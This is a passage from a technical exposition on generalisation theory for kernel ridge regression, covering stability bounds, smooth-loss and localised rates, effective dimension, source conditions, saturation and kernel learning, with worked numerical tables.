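| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.081 | 0.048 |

Always predicting ½ gives an absolute error of at most 0.5, so the margins at 10,000 examples are close to useless. The penalty here is also heavy, and with λ = n^(−1/2) instead, the 2026 margin stays above 1, the largest possible loss, until n is about 76,000.

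### How the last proof avoids log n

Both 2026 proofs start from the terms g_i and split each one into a part that depends only on z_i and a remainder h_i. The first parts are independent and bounded, and they produce the sampling term. Each h_i averages to zero over z_i with the other examples fixed, and over the other examples with z_i fixed. The only hard step is bounding the sum of the h_i.

The August proof first treats the case in which every example is a coin flip. It then extends to other distributions by pairing each example with an independent copy and flipping a coin to choose between them.

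The November proof bounds the pth-moment norm of the sum by bounding the average product of the sum and a test function u. Here u can be any function of the sample whose norm of order q = p/(p − 1) is 1. The proof has four steps.

- Rewrite the average product as a sum over pairs of examples (i, j). Each term multiplies the change in h_i when z_j is replaced, which is at most 2γ, by a quantity built from u. That quantity compares the original sample with the samples in which z_i, z_j or both are replaced.
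- Treat the pairs together by choosing one at random, with probability proportional to the square of its sensitivity. The n(n − 1) separate quantities become a single operator acting on u, and this operator never increases the root-mean-square size of u.
- Show that the operator's output exceeds a level t with probability at most 5/t times the average of |u|. The proof splits u into a part with small mean square and a part built from a function v that is zero on most samples. The second part matters only if v is nonzero on one of the four samples in the comparison, so a union bound covers four events, however large n is.
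- Interpolate between the last two results to control the norm of order q. The constant grows in proportion to p, and the norm of the sum is then at most 15p times n times the sensitivity.

The block argument of Bousquet and colleagues sums log₂ n bounds, one for each scale. The union over four samples replaces that sum, which removes the logarithm.

### The matching lower bound

No general argument from γ and M alone can improve on γ log(1/δ) by more than a constant. Bousquet and colleagues had shown this for sums of abstract functions that satisfy the same conditions as the g_i, but their functions took values of order nγ, which a learner with a bounded loss can't produce.

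*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) explains why the obvious construction fails. That construction gives each example a random sign, and the learner predicts with amplitude γT, where T is the sum of the signs. The gap is γT²/n, which reaches γp with probability of about e^(−p). But the amplitude is then about γ√(np), which reaches the limit on the loss just where γp starts to exceed the sampling term. Clipping to that limit therefore removes the part of the tail where γp would be the larger term.

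Dewasurendra's learner uses random-sign features, typically exponentially many in n. With small probability, one of them has an extreme sum on the training sample. The learner then relies on that feature with amplitude of order γp, which stays within the limit. A single learning problem of this kind, with absolute error and all labels zero, matches the upper bound at every failure probability e^(−p) with p between 1 and a fixed fraction of n. The construction in the November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen covers every p ≥ 1.

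These two learners are constructed as bad cases, and neither is a penalised kernel model. A kernel model may well have a smaller tail, but the value of γ alone is not enough to prove it.

One such piece of information is V, the variance of the fitted model's loss on a new example. The sampling term in the November bound is √(V log(1/δ)/n) + M log(1/δ)/n. A loss between 0 and M with mean R has variance at most R(M − R), so the sampling term shrinks when the expected loss is small. In *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) bound the expected loss by (1 + η) times the training loss plus terms in γ log n and M/n. They warn that in ridge regression, lowering the penalty lowers the training loss but raises γ. With noisy labels, the expected loss never falls below σ², so for regression the 1/√n term usually stays.

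### Losses without an upper limit

All these bounds need a finite M, which squared error under Gaussian noise lacks, and its γ is infinite too.

*Stability beyond bounded differences* (Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues, 2026) lets the effect of a replacement depend on the examples involved. Swapping z_i for z_i′ may change the loss by up to β·H(z_i, z_i′), where H is random and needs only a finite pth moment for some p > 2. A similar condition limits how much the fitted loss varies between test points. The tail of the gap then has a Gaussian part and a polynomial part, as in the Fuk–Nagaev inequality. In the stability term, the Gaussian part is of order β√n and the polynomial part is of order β(n/δ)^(1/p).

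The bound vanishes only if β shrinks faster than 1/√n, which for a Lipschitz loss requires λ to be much larger than n^(−1/2).

Kernel ridge regression doesn't directly satisfy the condition, because H may depend only on the two examples swapped. The change in squared loss at a test point is the change in the prediction times a factor that depends on the test label and, through the fit, on all the training labels. Measuring loss by absolute error avoids this problem.

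Lei and colleagues simulated ridge regression with five features, 500 or 1,000 examples, λ = 1 and 50,000 repetitions. The noise had finite moments only below order ν, so the squared noise had finite moments only below order ν/2. If the tail of the gap is polynomial with exponent ν/2, a gap above y should be 1.5^(ν/2) times as likely as a gap above 1.5y. For large y, the measured ratios settled near that value, which is 1.56 for ν = 2.2 and 2.44 for ν = 4.4. These results support a polynomial tail, though for ν = 2.2 the squared noise has infinite variance and the theorem for p > 2 does not apply.

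### Excess risk at rate 1/n

Stability also bounds how far the fit is from the best available function. The argument that proved consistency from the uniform bound carries over, with γ as the average gap for f̂ and no average gap for a fixed function f. So, on average,

R(f̂) + λ‖f̂‖² ≤ R(f) + λ‖f‖² + L²b²/(λn).

If λ is held fixed, the last term shrinks like 1/n. This is the known rate for strongly convex objectives, but it applies to the distance from the best *penalised* function, so the penalty λ‖f‖² remains. Setting λ = Lb/(‖f‖√n) makes the two terms equal and gives a total of 2Lb‖f‖/√n, the same rate in n as the Rademacher argument.

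Proving the 1/n term for nearly every sample took longer. Excess risk is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies, but it replaces 1/n with 1/(δn). Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy report that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked in 2009 whether a better dependence on δ was possible. We can't settle this question with the generalisation bounds above, because their sampling term of 1/√n appears even for a method that ignores the data.

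Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy avoided it as Mendelson did, by comparing f̂ with the best function f* on the same sample. Let x be the excess risk, and suppose each example's loss is Lipschitz with constant L₁ and strongly convex with constant μ. Strong convexity gives ‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ 2x/μ, so the mean square of the difference between the losses of f̂ and f* is at most Bx, where B = 2L₁²/μ. The sampling error of the difference is then of order √(Bx·log(1/δ)/n), and solving for x gives an excess risk of order B log(1/δ)/n. The stability term adds a factor of log n, so the full bound is of order L₁² log n·log(1/δ)/(μn). Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed that log n as well in November.

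A penalised kernel model with a convex Lipschitz loss fits this setting once λ‖f‖² is added to the loss on each example. Every minimiser has norm at most Lb/(2λ), and on the ball of that radius, L₁ is at most 2Lb and μ = 2λ. With high probability, the penalised expected loss of f̂ exceeds its minimum by at most order L²b² log(1/δ)/(λn). For λ near n^(−1/2), this gap is again of order 1/√n, but it now depends only logarithmically on δ.

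The rate can be faster under further conditions. In *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) obtain log²(n)/n² for smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a constant multiple of the excess risk. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen obtain 1/n² without the logarithms, but only when the gradients of the individual losses hardly vary at the best function. They also show that this rate can't hold in general without such a limit on gradient noise. In regression with noisy labels, the gradients do vary at the best function, and the bound stays at 1/n.

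## Smoothness, effective dimension and faster rates

The uniform and stability arguments both give excess risk bounds no better than order 1/√n. Faster rates need an assumption beyond a finite target norm. This assumption is usually called smoothness, a term that can describe the loss, the kernel or the target.

| What is smooth | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Its slope changes gradually | A small training loss comes with a small generalisation gap |
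| Kernel | Its eigenvalues fall quickly | The fit has few directions in which to follow noise |
| Target | Its coefficients fall quickly compared with the eigenvalues | The penalty distorts the target less |

Only a smooth loss leads to a statement about the training loss. Smooth kernels and smooth targets lead to bounds on the excess risk.

### A smooth loss

A loss is H-smooth if changing the prediction by t changes its slope by at most Ht. Squared error has H = 2. Absolute error is not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to +1 where the error is zero.

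A smooth loss that is never negative has a small slope wherever its value is small, because a steep slope can flatten only gradually and would carry the loss below zero. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) shows that the slope is at most √(4H × loss), where H is the maximum rate at which the slope can change. For squared error the slope is exactly 2√loss, so a prediction error of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.2 and a prediction error of 3 gives a slope of 6.

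The uniform bound over a ball used the steepest slope of the loss for every function. Srebro and colleagues use a slope that depends on the function's own training loss. Let C be the largest Rademacher complexity that the ball can have on any sample of size n, which is at most Bb/√n, and suppose that the loss lies between 0 and M. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the ball satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + A·[√R_n(f)·(√H·(ln n)^1.5·C + √(M ln(1/δ)/n)) + H(ln n)³C² + M ln(1/δ)/n],

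where A is a constant below 100,000. As the training loss falls to zero, the margin falls from order 1/√n to order 1/n, apart from logarithms.

The constants make the bound useless as a number. For a ball of radius 5 with b = 1, the C² term in the proof stays above 1 until n reaches about 400 billion. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*, prove a version without hidden constants for linear models on Gaussian features. For squared error it reads

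(1 − ε)·R(f) ≤ (√R_n(f) + C)²,

where C is now essentially the Rademacher complexity at the norm of f, and ε shrinks like 1/√n up to logarithms. The square root of squared error is the absolute error, whose slope never exceeds 1, so the square roots of the two losses differ by at most about C. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) shows that the constants in a bound of this kind are tight for ridge regression.

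With a norm of 5, b = 1 and 10,000 examples, C is 0.05. The next table leaves out ε and the other confidence terms. The contraction bound caps the loss at 9, so the slope of the loss is at most 6.

| Training loss | Limit on expected loss, contraction bound | Limit on expected loss, smooth-loss bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.134 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.103 |

The smooth-loss margin is 0.0125 at a training loss of 0.01 and 0.1025 at a training loss of 1. A small training loss therefore indicates the expected loss more closely in absolute terms, although the margin is larger relative to the loss. This holds only at a fixed norm, because a model that lowers its training loss by raising its norm also raises C.

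In the 100-point example of pure noise, the training loss is 0.789σ² and C at the typical fitted norm is 0.33σ. The actual loss on fresh labels is 1.07σ². The smooth-loss bound gives a limit of about 1.5σ² if ε is ignored, compared with about 7σ² from the contraction bound. But ε is not negligible at 100 examples, and the features of most kernels are not Gaussian, so the 1.5σ² limit is illustrative, not guaranteed.

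Srebro and colleagues also use stability to analyse the penalised fit. How much the fit changes when one example is replaced depends on the slopes of the loss at the examples involved, which are small when the losses are small. For kernel ridge regression, their argument implies that the average gap is at most 32b²/(λn) times the average expected loss. With b = 1, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 32% of the average expected loss. Unlike the uniform-stability bounds, it holds under Gaussian noise.

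### How far a smooth loss can help

Absolute error has no bound of this kind. Suppose there are 2n equally likely inputs, k(x, x′) is 1 when the inputs are the same and 0 otherwise, and each input has a fixed label of either +1/√n or −1/√n. A function of norm √2 fits every label exactly. But a sample of n examples includes at most half of the inputs and gives no information about the signs at the others, so every method has an average absolute error of at least 1/(2√n) for some choice of signs. Under squared error, predicting zero at the unseen inputs adds at most 1/n to the average error.

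Noise limits squared error too. When the best expected loss is σ², the training loss of a sensible fit stays near σ², so the margin is again of order σ/√n. Srebro and colleagues show that the excess risk can also be this large. Their example uses √n/σ inputs with unrelated target values, each of which adds about σ²/n to the excess risk. The number of values to learn grows with n, so the kernel must change with n too. A fixed kernel with decaying eigenvalues therefore rules out this example.

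### Localisation

Localisation restricts the uniform bound to functions near the best one in the class. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2004) explains that a bound based on the whole class can't give a rate faster than 1/√n.

As in the stability bounds on excess risk, the rate improves because each function's loss is compared with the best function's loss on the same sample, and the difference varies little when the two functions are close. For squared error, this holds if the functions and labels are bounded and the class is convex. Wu describes how to localise in stages. The ordinary uniform bound shows that the fitted function lies within some distance of the target. Applying the bound again, only to functions within that distance, gives a smaller distance, and this is repeated until the distance stops shrinking.

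For a kernel, the eigenvalues determine how much each stage helps. Let h be the difference between a function and the target, with norm at most 1 and mean square at most r. Its coefficients satisfy Σ h_j²/μ_j ≤ 1 and Σ h_j² ≤ r, so h_j² is at most the smaller of r and μ_j. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the Rademacher complexity of these differences by

√((2/n) Σ min(r, μ_j)).

If μ_j = 1/j², about 1/√r terms equal r and the remaining terms add up to about √r, so the bound is about 2r^(1/4)/√n. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring the other constants, we can start from r = 1 and repeatedly replace r with the bound. This gives 0.02, then 0.0075, then 0.0059, and converges to about 0.0054. For general n, the limit is about 2.5n^(−2/3), which falls faster than 1/√n.

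Bartlett and colleagues prove that the excess risk is at most a constant times this fixed point, plus a confidence term of order ln(1/δ)/n. They also give a version for kernels that uses the eigenvalues of K, which can be computed from the sample. One constant in their main theorem is 704, so the result establishes a rate but does not give a useful bound at 10,000 examples.

### Effective dimension

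The effective dimension is

N(λ) = Σ μ_j/(μ_j + λ),

where the μ_j are the eigenvalues of the kernel operator. The degrees of freedom df(λ) are the same sum over the eigenvalues of K/n. Since μ_j/(μ_j + λ) lies between half of min(1, μ_j/λ) and all of it, the fixed point r from localisation is at most 4N(r)/n. Both methods count the directions whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold.

Suppose μ_j = j^(−α) with α > 1. Each term is then 1/(1 + λj^α). The terms fall as j increases, so an integral bounds the sum. Substituting j = λ^(−1/α)·u gives

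N(λ) ≤ ∫₀^∞ dj/(1 + λj^α) = λ^(−1/α) ∫₀^∞ du/(1 + u^α).

The last integral equals the constant (π/α)/sin(π/α), and the sum is less than the integral by at most 1. So N(λ) grows like λ^(−1/α).

| λ | N(λ), α = 2 | N(λ), α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.0001 | 156.6 | 10.6 |

The eigenvalues in the 100-point example are the first 100 in the α = 2 column, and its df(λ) is 14.2 at λ = 0.01. If the eigenvalues instead fall exponentially, N(λ) grows only like ln(1/λ) as λ shrinks.

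For a kernel whose function space consists of functions with q square-integrable derivatives in d dimensions, α = 2q/d. When q = 2, α is 4 in one dimension and 4/3 in three. The variance of the predictions is at most about σ²N(λ)/n, so a smoother kernel lets a user lower λ further before the fit starts to follow noise.

### The source condition

Lowering λ reduces the bias, and how much it does so depends on the target. Write the target as g = Σ v_j φ_j. It satisfies a source condition with exponent s if

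Σ v_j²/μ_j^s ≤ G²

for some finite G. With s = 1, this says that g lies in the kernel's function space with norm at most G. With s below 1, g may lie outside the space, and with s above 1, it is smoother than a typical member.

The exponent s describes the target's smoothness relative to a kernel. If the target has t derivatives and the kernel's space requires q, then s = t/q. A target with one derivative has s = 1 under a first-order Sobolev kernel and s = ½ under a second-order one.

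With unlimited data, the fit keeps a fraction μ_j/(μ_j + λ) of v_j, so the squared bias is Σ v_j²λ²/(μ_j + λ)². Each term equals v_j²/μ_j^s times

λ^s · μ_j^s·λ^(2−s)/(μ_j + λ)².

When s is between 0 and 2, the fraction is at most 1, because neither μ_j nor λ exceeds their sum. The squared bias is therefore at most G²λ^s.

### The operator argument

Caponnetto and De Vito (2007) combined these bounds on bias and variance to get the optimal rates for targets in the function space. Fischer and Steinwart (2017), in *Sobolev Norm Learning Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms*, extended the argument to targets outside that space. The argument is based on the exact solution and does not involve comparing training loss with expected loss.

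Let T be the kernel operator and T̂ its sample version, which sends f to (1/n) Σ f(x_i)k(·, x_i). The fit is f̂ = (T̂ + λ)⁻¹ (1/n) Σ y_i k(·, x_i). Let f_λ be the fit with unlimited data, f_λ = (T + λ)⁻¹Tg. The error f̂ − g is the sum of f_λ − g, whose mean square is at most G²λ^s, and f̂ − f_λ. Subtracting (T̂ + λ)f_λ from the sample average shows that

f̂ − f_λ = (T̂ + λ)⁻¹ [(1/n) Σ (y_i − f_λ(x_i))k(·, x_i) − λf_λ].

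The definition of f_λ gives λf_λ = T(g − f_λ), which is the expected value of (y − f_λ(x))k(·, x). The bracket is therefore an average of n independent random functions minus its mean.

Fischer and Steinwart measure the bracket after applying (T + λ)^(−1/2), which weights each direction according to how strongly the fit responds to it. The average of ‖(T + λ)^(−1/2)k(·, x)‖² over inputs is the effective dimension N(λ), so Bernstein's inequality bounds the weighted bracket's squared size by a multiple of σ²N(λ)/n, plus smaller terms. Bernstein's inequality needs sub-exponential noise, and the Fuk–Nagaev inequality replaces it when the noise is heavy-tailed.

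The last step is to replace T̂ by T in the inverse. If the difference T − T̂, with (T + λ)^(−1/2) applied on both sides, has size at most 2/3, a geometric series shows that the replacement increases the bound by a factor of at most 3. This condition holds with high probability once n exceeds a multiple of λ^(−a)·ln(1/λ), where the exponent a depends on how large the eigenfunctions can be at single inputs. For any bounded kernel, a = 1 works, and if the eigenfunctions have a common bound, any a above 1/α works.

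The constants are again large. Fischer and Steinwart's bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−τ), and its main term is 576τ²σ²N(λ)/n, which is about 11,000σ²N(λ)/n at 95% confidence.

### The rate, and one case in numbers

Apart from constants, the excess risk is at most λ^s + λ^(−1/α)/n. The two terms are equal at λ = n^(−α/(sα+1)), which gives an excess risk of order

n^(−sα/(sα+1)).

When s ≥ 1, no method can improve on this rate for all targets that satisfy the source condition. For s < 1, the argument requires a bounded target and s + 1/α > a. With α = 2, the second condition holds for every s > 0 if the eigenfunctions are bounded, but requires s > ½ if only the kernel is bounded. Fischer and Steinwart prove that the rate is optimal when s ≥ a. The optimal rate for smaller s has been an open problem for decades.

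For targets with t derivatives in d dimensions, sα = 2t/d for any kernel smoothness q, because a smoother kernel raises α and lowers s by the same factor. Fischer and Steinwart require only that q exceed both t and d/2, and the rate is then n^(−2t/(2t+d)). For targets with one derivative, the rate is n^(−2/3) in one dimension and n^(−1/6) in ten dimensions, where halving the excess risk takes 64 times as much data.

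Suppose α = 2 and s = 1, with μ_j = 1/j² and ‖g‖ = σ = 1. If we treat T̂ as equal to T, the excess risk is at most λ + π/(2n√λ). This bound is smallest at λ = (π/(4n))^(2/3), where it equals 3λ.

| n | Best λ | Limit on excess risk | Average gap, 2N(λ)/n | Standard deviation of the noise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0055 | 0.0072 | 0.014 |
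| 1,000,000 | 0.000085 | 0.00026 | 0.00034 | 0.0014 |

The noise average in the last column falls like 1/√n, more slowly than the excess risk and the average gap, which fall like n^(−2/3). At 10,000 examples, the standard deviation of the noise average is more than twice the excess risk, so the training loss is too noisy to measure how close the model is to the best predictor.

### What the rates imply for reading a training loss

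A rate theorem guarantees that a good predictor exists at a suitable λ. It does not certify the loss of a particular fit, because its bound depends on s, α, G and σ², not on the training loss. The eigenvalues of K/n give an indication of α, but s and G depend on the unknown target.

Suppose a user with 10,000 examples assumes s = 1 and picks λ = 0.0018, as in the table. If the target has s = ¼ with G = 1, the limit on the squared bias is λ^(1/4) = 0.21, over 100 times the 0.0018 that the user expected. A bias of that size would raise the training loss too, but a training loss of 1.2 could also come from noise with variance 1.2 and almost no bias. In both cases the training loss is a fair estimate of the expected loss, but the user can't tell from it how much of the loss a better λ would remove and how much no predictor can avoid.

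### Saturation at s = 2

The bound on the squared bias stops improving at s = 2. Ridge regression shrinks the target's component along the first eigenfunction by a fraction λ/(μ_1 + λ), however smooth the target is, so the squared bias can't fall faster than λ². Balancing λ² against the variance term λ^(−1/α)/n gives a rate of n^(−2α/(2α+1)), which is n^(−4/5) for α = 2. With s = 4 and the same α, the optimal rate would be n^(−8/9).

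Theorists had conjectured for decades that this limit is real and not a weakness of the proofs. Li, Zhang and Lin (2023) proved it in *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression*. For any nonzero target with s ≥ 2, non-vanishing noise and a Hölder-continuous kernel, no sequence of penalties that goes to zero gives a faster rate.

Gradient descent with early stopping does not saturate. When stopped at time 1/λ, it leaves a fraction exp(−μ_j/λ) of the target unfitted along direction j. With μ_j = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, that fraction is 0.005%, compared with 9% for ridge regression.

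Li and colleagues tested this with the kernel min(x, x′) on [0, 1], which has α = 2. Their target was the kernel's second eigenfunction, which satisfies the source condition for every s. They used between 1,000 and 5,000 examples, set λ to the order that would be best for an assumed s, and estimated the exponent of the rate from 100 trials per sample size.

| Assumed s | Ridge regression | Gradient descent, stopped early |
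|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 3.5 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Ridge regression's rate peaks at 0.80, the predicted limit. Setting the penalty for a smoother target makes the rate worse, because the larger penalty adds bias that the smoothness can't offset.

### Hölder classes

The source condition measures smoothness on average over the inputs, while Hölder classes measure it locally. For t between 0 and 1, a function has Hölder smoothness t if its values at x and x′ differ by at most a constant times |x − x′|^t. For larger t, a similar condition applies to its derivatives.

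Hou and Li (2026), in *Kernel Ridge Regression over Hölder Classes*, prove that kernel ridge regression reaches the optimal rate n^(−2t/(2t+d)) over these classes. The result requires that the kernel's norm is equivalent to a Sobolev norm with t + d/2 derivatives, the noise is sub-Gaussian, and the input density stays between two positive constants. Differentiating the same fit also estimates derivatives of order m < t at their optimal rate, n^(−2(t−m)/(2t+d)).

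The penalty in this result is of order 1/n. At that order, every stability bound is at least of the order of the largest possible loss, but the average gap is small. For t = d = 1, the eigenvalues fall like j^(−3). If they equal j^(−3) and λ = 1/n, then at 10,000 examples N(λ) is about 25 and the average gap is about 0.005σ², while the stability bound at the typical slope 2σ is 4σ²b².

Error at a single input is harder to control than average error. Hou and Li construct kernels that meet the norm condition and have the optimal average error, but whose worst-case bias at one point does not go to zero when t ≤ d/2. A kernel built from localised wavelets avoids this and attains the optimal rates at a point and uniformly over inputs. For the Gaussian kernel with a shrinking bandwidth, Hou and Li prove a uniform error rate with the optimal power of n, multiplied by a logarithmic factor of (1 +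 ln n)^(7d/2) when no derivatives are involved. In one dimension with 10,000 examples, that factor is about 3,400.

### Many input dimensions

All these rates apply when the dimension d is fixed and n grows. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending to Product Kernels*, let n grow like d^γ for a fixed power γ. They study kernels that are products of one-dimensional kernels, including a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth growing like √d on Gaussian inputs. Previous results of this kind mostly covered inputs on a sphere or required strong conditions on the eigenfunctions.

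The eigenvalues of these kernels come in groups, with about d^i eigenvalues of size about d^(−i) for each whole number i, so no single α describes them. Ridge regression is optimal for s ≤ 1, except at very small sample sizes when s ≤ ½. Saturation occurs for every s > 1, but only at some sample sizes. With s = 1.5 and n = d^1.5, for example, ridge regression has an excess risk of order d^(−1.25), while the best possible order is d^(−1.5). In 100 dimensions these are 0.0032 and 0.001, ignoring constants. A penalty large enough to keep noise out of the d directions in the second group also shrinks the first group.

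The excess risk can also stay level over long ranges of n. Take s = 1 and d = 100, with σ and all constants equal to 1. The source condition limits the part of the target in the second group to a mean square of about 0.01. Learning its 100 directions adds a variance of 100/n, which exceeds 0.01 until n reaches 10,000. The best ridge fit therefore has an excess risk of about 0.01 between 100 and 10,000 examples. The excess risk then falls to about 0.0001 at a million examples, where the next plateau begins. Part of the target is still unlearned on the first plateau, but a user who saw no improvement from 1,000 to 5,000 examples might conclude that only noise was left.

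## When the kernel is learned from the same data

The bounds and rates so far are for a kernel fixed before the data arrive. In practice, people tune at least the bandwidth on the training sample, which can improve the fit. *A Variational Analysis of Kernel Learning with Learnable Linear Transformations* (Li and Ruan, 2026) gives an example in which the inputs have standard deviation w and the target is sin(x/w). With a fixed Sobolev kernel and a fixed λ, the fit is poor when w is very large or very small. Dividing the inputs by w gives the same easy problem for every w.

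Tuning the kernel on the same data makes S depend on the labels. The correction 2σ²·df(λ)/n then no longer gives the average gap between training and expected loss, and a bound derived for the ball of one fixed kernel no longer applies to the fitted function.

### Narrowing a Gaussian kernel

Take a Gaussian kernel and n distinct inputs, and let the bandwidth h shrink. The kernel values between different inputs go to zero while the diagonal of K stays at 1, so K tends to the identity matrix. For inputs 0.01 apart and h = 0.002, neighbours already have a kernel value of only 0.000004. With K = I, the solution is α = y/(1 + nλ). The residuals are nλα, so

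training loss = (nλ/(1 + nλ))² × mean of y²

penalised objective = nλ/(1 + nλ) × mean of y².

The fitted function has n spikes, one per label, and is close to zero everywhere else. Its expected loss is therefore E y², the same as for always predicting zero. The table gives each loss as a fraction of the mean squared label.

| n | λ | nλ | Training loss | Penalised objective | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
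| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

These fractions are the same for any labels, including pure noise. When nλ is small, picking the bandwidth that minimises the training loss or the penalised objective will usually produce the spikes.

A larger nλ prevents this. Suppose the target has mean square G² and the noise has variance σ². A wider kernel that fits the target with few degrees of freedom has an objective close to σ². The objective for the spikes is (G² + σ²)·nλ/(1 + nλ), which is lower whenever nλ is below σ²/G². If signal and noise are equally strong, minimising the objective over h selects the spikes when nλ is below 1, and minimising the training loss selects them when nλ is below 2.4. If G² is a tenth of σ², the thresholds are 10 for the objective and 20 for the training loss.

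At a fixed λ, nλ passes both thresholds once n is large enough. The λ of 0.0018 that suited 10,000 examples in the last section gives nλ = 18, which is large enough for a strong signal, but for the weak one the training loss would still favour the spikes. If λ is of order 1/n, as in Hou and Li's result for Hölder classes, nλ stays constant, so more data do not bring it closer to the thresholds.

### A kernel built from the labels

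More data help in the Gaussian case because the spikes don't overlap, so every label adds separately to the norm. A richer family of kernels can avoid this growth in the norm. Suppose the family contains k(x, x′) = s(x)s(x′) for every function s with values +1 and −1, and the labels are coin flips with the same two values. Choosing s to match the labels gives K = yyᵀ, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is n. Each fitted value is then 1/(1 + λ) times its label.

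At λ = 0.01 the training loss is 0.0001 and the penalised objective is 0.0099 for every n. The degrees of freedom are only 0.99, so with 100 examples the corrected training loss is 0.02, but the loss on fresh labels at the same inputs is 1.98. Efron's covariance formula still gives the correct gap between the training loss and the loss on fresh labels, but the covariances now include the effect of searching for s, so the diagonal of S no longer gives them.

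In *On the Complexity of Learning the Kernel Matrix*, Bousquet and Herrmann gave an early warning of this kind for support vector machines, classifiers that maximise the margin between two classes. If the eigenvectors of the kernel are fixed and only the eigenvalues vary, the complexity of the class exceeds that of a single kernel by only a logarithmic factor. But choosing the kernel with the largest margin still overfits without a further constraint on the class.

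### The price of choosing among p kernels

Suppose a user has p kernels, fixed before seeing the data, with k(x,x) at most b² for each. Using the data to pick one of them loosens the bound only slightly. A union bound over the p kernels, like the earlier one over radii, changes only the confidence term, from M√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to M√(ln(2p/δ)/(2n)). With 10,000 examples, M = 9σ² and 95% confidence, going from one kernel to a thousand raises that term from 0.12σ² to 0.21σ².

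Multiple kernel learning fits a weighted combination Σ θ_m k_m, with nonnegative weights θ_m that add up to 1. There are infinitely many combinations, so a union bound over them isn't available, but the Rademacher complexity is easy to work out. For random signs s and a ball of radius B, the best match to the signs is

(B/n)·√(Σ θ_m sᵀK_m s).

The sum inside the root is linear in the weights, so its largest value puts all the weight on one kernel. The complexity of all the combinations is therefore exactly that of picking the single best kernel after seeing the signs. Each √(sᵀK_m s) has mean at most b√n, and flipping one sign changes it by at most 2b, so it is sub-Gaussian around its mean with scale b√n. The largest of p such values is on average at most b√n(1 + √(2 ln p)), which gives

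Rademacher complexity ≤ (Bb/√n)·(1 + √(2 ln p)).

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *New Generalization Bounds for Learning Kernels*, prove a bound with this logarithmic dependence on p. *Regularization Techniques for Learning with Matrices* (2009) has a similar bound, with e√(ln p) in place of the bracket. In *Localized Multiple Kernel Learning* (2015), the weights vary between clusters of inputs. Its bound is also logarithmic in the number of kernels, and with one cluster it matches the bound of Cortes et al., which the paper describes as tight.

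If the squares of the weights, rather than the weights themselves, add up to at most 1, the largest value of Σ θ_m sᵀK_m s is the square root of the sum of the squares of the p terms sᵀK_m s. That is about b²n√p, and taking the square root gives a factor of p^(1/4), which Cortes and colleagues also prove. The factor is larger because the weights can now add up to √p, which makes the combined kernel larger.

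| Number of kernels p | Weights add up to 1: 1 + √(2 ln p) | Squared weights add up to 1: p^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.3 | 32 |

The bound is larger when kernels are multiplied together. *Learning the Kernel for Classification and Regression* (2017) tries to extend the p^(1/4) bound to polynomial combinations and gets √p, as expected if the p² products of pairs are treated as separate base kernels.

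An unweighted sum of m kernels can have k(x,x) as large as mb², which at a fixed norm can multiply the complexity by √m, or about 32 for a thousand kernels. *Optimality Implies Kernel Sum Classifiers are Statistically Efficient* (2019) reduces this factor to m^0.208, or about 4.2 for a thousand kernels. It uses the fact that the classifier is the optimum of a support vector machine, and assumes that the solution for each kernel alone is bounded. Letting the algorithm pick which subset of kernels to add brings a further factor of √(ln m).

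### Families with few parameters

A Gaussian kernel with a free bandwidth belongs to no finite list. Srebro and Ben-David (2006), in *Learning Bounds for Support Vector Machines with Learned Kernels*, measure such a family by its pseudodimension. This is the largest number of input pairs, each with its own threshold, for which the kernels in the family can produce every pattern of values above and below the thresholds. For a classifier with margin γ, they bound the estimation error by

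√((pseudodimension + 1/γ²)/n), up to logarithms.

The family of Gaussian kernels with one free bandwidth h has pseudodimension 1. Raising h raises every kernel value, so for any two pairs of inputs, one always crosses its threshold first, and one of the four above/below patterns never occurs. Tuning the bandwidth therefore adds almost nothing to the bound. The spikes are consistent with this because a function with spikes of height 1 at n training inputs has norm √n, which corresponds to 1/γ² = n and makes the bound at least 1.

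Linear combinations of p kernels, whose weights may be negative, have pseudodimension p. For these combinations, the logarithmic bounds are much better when p is large. *Regularization Techniques for Learning with Matrices* writes out the logarithms in Srebro and Ben-David's bound for comparison. With b = 1, a margin of 0.1 and 100,000 examples, and ignoring constants, that bound rises from 0.39 to 1.8 when the number of kernels increases from 10 to 10,000, while the logarithmic complexity bound rises from 0.13 to 0.26.

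### Learning a linear map of the inputs

A single bandwidth treats all directions alike. A more flexible model predicts with f(Ux), where U is a d×d matrix learned together with f, so that the kernel can be narrow in one direction and flat in another. If U sends a direction to zero, the model ignores it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Feature Learning in Kernel Models*, revised in 2026, minimise

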